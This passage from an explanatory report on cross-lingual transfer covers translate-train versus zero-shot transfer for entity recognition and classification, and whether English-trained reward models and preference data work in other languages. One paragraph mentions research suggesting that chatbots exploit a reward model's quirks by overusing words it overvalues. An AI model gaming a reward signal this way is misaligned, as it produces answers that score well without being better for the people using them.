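After translate-train, XLM-R large missed 5 of the 19 labelled uses of *trato* in the test, compared with one after zero-shot transfer and none after training on Spanish labels. For *sitio*, the figures were three, one and none of 14 uses. But the model missed three uses of *atención* with all three methods, so a word's absence from the training data does not always matter. For *comida* ("food" or "meal"), which the researchers describe as highly ambiguous, translate-train caused no extra errors. The model missed one of 98 uses after either translate-train or zero-shot transfer, and two after training on Spanish labels. These words illustrate how translated text differs from local text, but they account for only a handful of errors.

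Names of institutions show a similar problem with culture-bound vocabulary. Spanish newspapers often call the economics ministry simply *Economía*. English news more often mentions a "Treasury Department", which the translation program correctly translated as *Departamento del Tesoro*. The translated training data therefore gave the model no evidence that *Economía* could name an organisation. XLM-R large missed all eight such uses after translate-train but only two after zero-shot transfer.

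Function words caused far more errors. Spanish *de* ("of") occurs 450 times inside names in the test set. XLM-R large missed 33 of these after training on Spanish labels, 90 after zero-shot transfer and 264 after translate-train. García-Ferrero and colleagues blame errors in linking English words to their Spanish translations. In *Consejo General de la Arquitectura Técnica de España*, the name of a professional council, the programs failed to link "of" to *de la*. The manual check covered only restaurant reviews, where labelled phrases are usually shorter, so label projection may harm names more than that check suggests.

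Some apparent errors come from inconsistent labels. The Spanish data label *Gobierno* ("Government") as an organisation, but the English data do not. A model that learned the English rule would score lower on the Spanish data for following it, however good its translations or vectors were.

Developers can also put markers around the labelled words before translation and look for the markers afterwards. This avoids word links, but the markers can make the translation worse or disappear from it. *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (García Ferrero, 2024) presents T-Projection, which generates possible matches for a labelled phrase and then selects one. According to the thesis, it beats earlier label projection methods by a wide margin.

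### When translation beats zero-shot transfer

Translation usually wins when a translation program supports the target language but the multilingual model has seen little or none of it. Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, studied 40 low-resource languages, using XLM-R large and the translation model NLLB. Besides AmericasNLI, they used a test of sentiment in languages of Indonesia and a test of finding names in African languages. These are the scores for languages that NLLB supports:

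| Method | AmericasNLI | Sentiment, Indonesia | Names, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 71.2 | 47.9 |
| Translate-train, plus the English data | 62.4 | 79.7 | 64.1 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 80.9 | 54.1 |
| Translate-test, plus training on round-trip translations | 63.1 | 81.6 | 53.6 |

Every translation method beats zero-shot transfer. Translate-train is best for finding names, probably because it leaves the test sentences untranslated, whereas translate-test has to copy the predicted labels back onto the original sentences. Translate-test with round-trip translations added to the training data gave the best results on tasks that label whole texts.

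García-Ferrero and colleagues used the same encoder to find names and got the opposite result. The most likely reason is the choice of languages. XLM-R was trained on large amounts of Spanish, German, Dutch and Italian, but on only 3 of the 20 African languages. Translated training data gave it some exposure to the others, and this outweighed the errors in the translations. The two studies also differ in their datasets, translation programs and rules for projecting labels, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

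The results change when NLLB, the translation model, does not support the language. It supports only three of the ten languages in AmericasNLI, so for the other seven, Ebing and Glavaš used the supported language with the most similar linguistic features. Guessing on AmericasNLI would give about 33% accuracy.

| Method | Three supported languages | Seven unsupported languages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 44.2 |
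| Translate-train, plus the English data | 62.4 | 47.5 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 37.4 |

When a translation system doesn't support a language but does support a related one, translate-train still helps a little, because it produces proper sentences in the related language and the model can transfer what it learns from them. Translate-test is a poor choice in this case. Its accuracy falls close to chance because the system has to translate the input as if it were written in the related language.

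Better translation also helps translate-test much more than translate-train. For the three supported languages, replacing NLLB with Google Translate raised XLM-R's translate-test score from 52.9% to 64.8%, but its translate-train score only from 62.9% to 63.1%. A translation error in the test input can destroy the information needed for that answer, whereas errors in training data are spread over many examples and some cancel out. For African names, Google Translate raised the translate-test score from 54.1 to 59.0, still below the 65.3 for translate-train.

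When a program translates a language poorly, the method it uses to select words also matters. Ebing and Glavaš compared beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence, with random sampling, which picks each word at random from the more probable ones. On the AmericasNLI validation questions, translate-train scored 62.6% with beam search and 56.2% with random sampling. Artetxe and colleagues had found random sampling better, but mostly for languages with more text. A program that translates a language poorly probably assigns too much probability to wrong words, and random sampling selects those words more often than beam search does.

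These comparisons date from 2023. Translation has improved since, but *M-GATE* still shows a gap for low-resource languages. As translation gets better, translate-test should become useful in more languages, although even a better program may still translate Farsi's separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother as "uncle".

The tests may also favour translation, as XNLI does. AmericasNLI, the Indonesian test and parts of the African one consist of translated text, which Ebing and Glavaš note is often easier to translate.

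## Do preferences learned from English data hold in other languages?

Training a model on preferences from English data improves its answers to general questions in many other languages, but the evidence is weaker for questions about local culture. Developers call this kind of training "alignment", which has a different meaning in "representation alignment".

A *reward model* usually learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and a chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Using a reward model trained on English judgements to score Turkish answers is another case of zero-shot transfer.

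Let *r*(*a*) be the reward model's score for answer *a*. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer *a* to *b* is:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

If answer *a* scores 2 and answer *b* scores 1, the probability that *a* is preferred is 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward model that scored every Turkish answer five points too low would still rank Turkish answers correctly. Transfer fails when the error differs between the two answers being compared.

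### Using a reward model in another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve language models in another. They tested summaries in six languages and chatbot answers in three. One method, *best-of-n*, generates several answers and uses the reward model to pick one. The other, reinforcement learning, trains the language model to produce answers that score higher.

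Human judges then compared the results with the original models' output and preferred the new output in up to about 70% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the target language, and English was most often the best source. Grammatical similarity between the languages did not predict which pairs would work well.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit a reward model's quirks more easily when both use the same language. If a Spanish reward model overvalues certain Spanish words, a Spanish chatbot can learn to use them, but it will seldom use the English words that an English reward model overvalues. Their direct evidence is slight. The words in a text predicted a reward model's scores only a little better when the text was in the reward model's own language (*R*² of 0.65 compared with 0.63).

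Some of what transfers may also be a simple preference for longer answers, which requires little knowledge of the language. The chatbot reward models agreed with a rule based only on answer length 72.6% of the time, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone.

These experiments used languages with a fair amount of text, and the models had already learned the tasks from examples in the target language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) also reports that English-trained reward models score higher on average than those trained on the target language. However, *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable for low-resource languages of India.

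### How much accuracy do reward models lose?

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,900 English preference questions into 23 languages. Each question has a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher.

They compared three types of reward model. A *generative* one is a language model that explains which answer is better, and a *classifier* outputs a score. An *implicit* one comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Generative models lost an average of 3 points outside English, while the other two types lost more than 8. The table shows the change in percentage points for four of the best models.

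| Model | Type | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Generative | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1, 8B | Classifier | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| Tülu 2, 13B | Implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Scores fell least on average for reasoning questions, which have checkable answers. On ordinary chat, scores fell a lot only for the classifiers and the implicit model, while all seven generative models in the top ten lost less than 3 points.

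Part of the loss comes from the test's translations. Replacing NLLB's translations with Google's better ones raised scores by 1 to 3 points, a large gain compared with the generative models' average loss.

The gap has since narrowed. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.8% in English and 88.1% in the other languages. The 8-billion-parameter version of *mR3*, a reward model trained on 72 languages, scored 90.1% in English and 88.6% in the others. *CroCo* (2026) also found that two recent models beat the ones originally tested. Differences in testing may explain some of the progress, since GPT-4o scored 81.1% in the first study and 85.8% in the 2026 one.

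We can infer little about cultural preferences from a small gap on this test, because Gureja and colleagues did not test them. They also removed questions that depend on English words or grammar, such as requests for rhymes.

### What translation does to a pair of answers

Machine-translating English preference data is cheap, but the label stays the same while both answers change. If the translator turns a polite answer and a curt one into the same German text, they must get equal scores, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whichever one people chose. Translation can also make the label wrong by damaging the better answer more than the worse one.

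Some preferences never appear in the English data, such as whether a German would prefer to be addressed as *du* or *Sie*. None of the studies described here measures how much politeness or tone the data lose in translation.

Wu and colleagues measured the overall effect of translation in one setting and found it was small. When they translated the judgements and trained a new reward model on them, the resulting summaries beat those of the original models 57.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% when they used the source-language reward model directly. Both figures are averages over 30 language pairs, and another language model judged the summaries.

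There is also direct evidence that models used as judges can favour translated style. Zhang and colleagues gave judges a text written by a person and a version of it translated into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders and discarded cases where the judge changed its choice. The measure of bias was:

bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

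GPT-4o showed this bias both in languages with a lot of text and, more strongly, in languages with little. The judges tended to prefer text whose vectors were closer to those of English and whose words were easier to predict from an English translation. These correlations do not establish what causes the bias.

A judge can have this bias and still choose the human version most of the time. In one test, a judge with ordinary fine-tuning preferred the translated text in 24.7% of its consistent judgements. A training method designed to reduce the bias lowered that share to 8.3%.

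If such a judge labels the training data, a chatbot could learn to write in a translated style. Data in which both answers are translations carry a different risk, because they contain no natural writing for the reward model to learn from. Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' bias but not its effect on chatbots trained with them.

### English preferences or preferences in many languages?

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tried to avoid these problems by pairing a translated answer with one written directly in the target language. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 on 50,000 prompts in English, five languages or 23 languages. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. The two answers also came from different models, and the model whose answers were translated was mainly proficient in English, so the 91%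 figure does not measure the harm from translation alone.

They compared DPO with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then judged each trained model's answers against those of the original Aya-23. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

| Training languages | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | RLOO, languages not trained on |
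|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 | 46.3 / 39.3 |
| Five languages | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 | 54.9 / 35.5 |
| All 23 | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 | – |

Preference training in English helped a little in other languages, and training on five languages with RLOO helped much more, even in the 18 languages left out. This gain cannot come from learning to reject the dataset's translated answers, because RLOO scores only the model's own answers. RLOO on all 23 languages also raised the English win rate from 47.5% to 53.0%, although the training data contained only about 2,000 English prompts.

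The prompts were translations from English, and the test questions deliberately avoided cultural and geographical references. The results therefore concern general helpfulness.

More recent work on reinforcement learning for reasoning also finds that English is often not the best training language. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), Bengali transferred best to Chinese in two of the models, while Swahili and Telugu benefited more from data in the language itself. The training rewarded correct answers rather than answers people prefer, so these results are only indirect evidence about preferences.

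### Preferences from native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) collected 3,490 cultural questions, most about Chinese, Arab and Japanese life. Native speakers rated answers to each question from 1 to 10. The team trained models on the highest- and lowest-rated answers, then tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the models' answers against human-written ones, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

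The table compares CARE with general-purpose preference data. The scores are averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all trained with DPO.

| Preference data | Source | Chinese questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.27 | 3.84 |
| OpenOrca | Translated from English | 5.11 | 3.99 |
| UltraFeedback | Translated from English | 5.35 | 4.18 |
| HelpSteer3 | Human judgements, not translated | 5.03 | not tested |
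| CARE | Native speakers, about culture | 5.75 | 4.29 |

CARE works best, probably because of its subject matter rather than because it isn't translated. HelpSteer3 isn't translated either, yet it did worse in Chinese than both translated datasets. CARE also benefits because its training and test questions come from the same collection. Training on CARE helped in most cases on two outside tests of cultural knowledge, but not on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

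When Guo and colleagues held the number of preference pairs constant, they got the best results on Chinese and Arab culture from local data that mixed questions about local and foreign cultures.

### Are the losses concentrated on idioms and local culture?

None of these studies directly tests whether preferences learned from English data hold in other languages. A direct test would compare reward models trained on English judgements with those trained on local judgements, separately for idioms and for ordinary questions. CARE and a test called CARB provide partial evidence.

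One of CARE's five categories, "literacy", covers language, proverbs and slang. Averaged over the four models and three languages, training on CARE raised literacy scores by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.58 for everyday cultural knowledge. Native speakers also found literacy questions hard, knowing the answers to 56% of the Chinese ones, 23% of the Japanese and 20% of the Arabic, compared with at least 90% of the everyday questions in each language.

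The Japanese results suggest that missing knowledge is a larger obstacle than wrong preferences. These are the literacy scores, each based on 30 questions, of three models and their Swallow versions, which have further training in Japanese:

| Model | Original | With CARE | Swallow version | Swallow with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.97 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 5.40 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 2.33 | 2.93 | 5.10 | 5.50 |
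| Mistral, 7B | 1.20 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.53 |

Further training in Japanese helped far more than preference data alone. A model that does not know what a proverb means cannot reliably learn its meaning from judgements about which answer is better.

CARB tests reward models rather than chatbots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), largely the same team that later studied translated style, built it from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language (tested through idioms). Reward models did worst on values, not on idioms. CARB does not compare English and local training data, so this result shows which subjects are difficult, but not which lose most in transfer.

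CARB shows that a reward model can do well on translated general questions and badly on cultural ones. In Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, GPT-4o and the smaller RRM-7B both scored about 80% on M-RewardBench. On CARB, where guessing gives 25%, GPT-4o scored 72.3% and RRM-7B 40.9%. When Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train chatbots, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' performance on cultural tests, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

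They also altered answers to see what the reward models responded to. The best reward models responded most to changes in cultural content, while weaker ones responded more to rephrasing, a change of language or the removal of words naming the culture.

Training on preferences that include cultural questions can correct much of this weakness. When the team retrained RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on such data, the model's CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. Some of that gain may come from similarities between the team's training data and its test. The model's score on M-RewardBench, a translated test, rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed most of the improvement.
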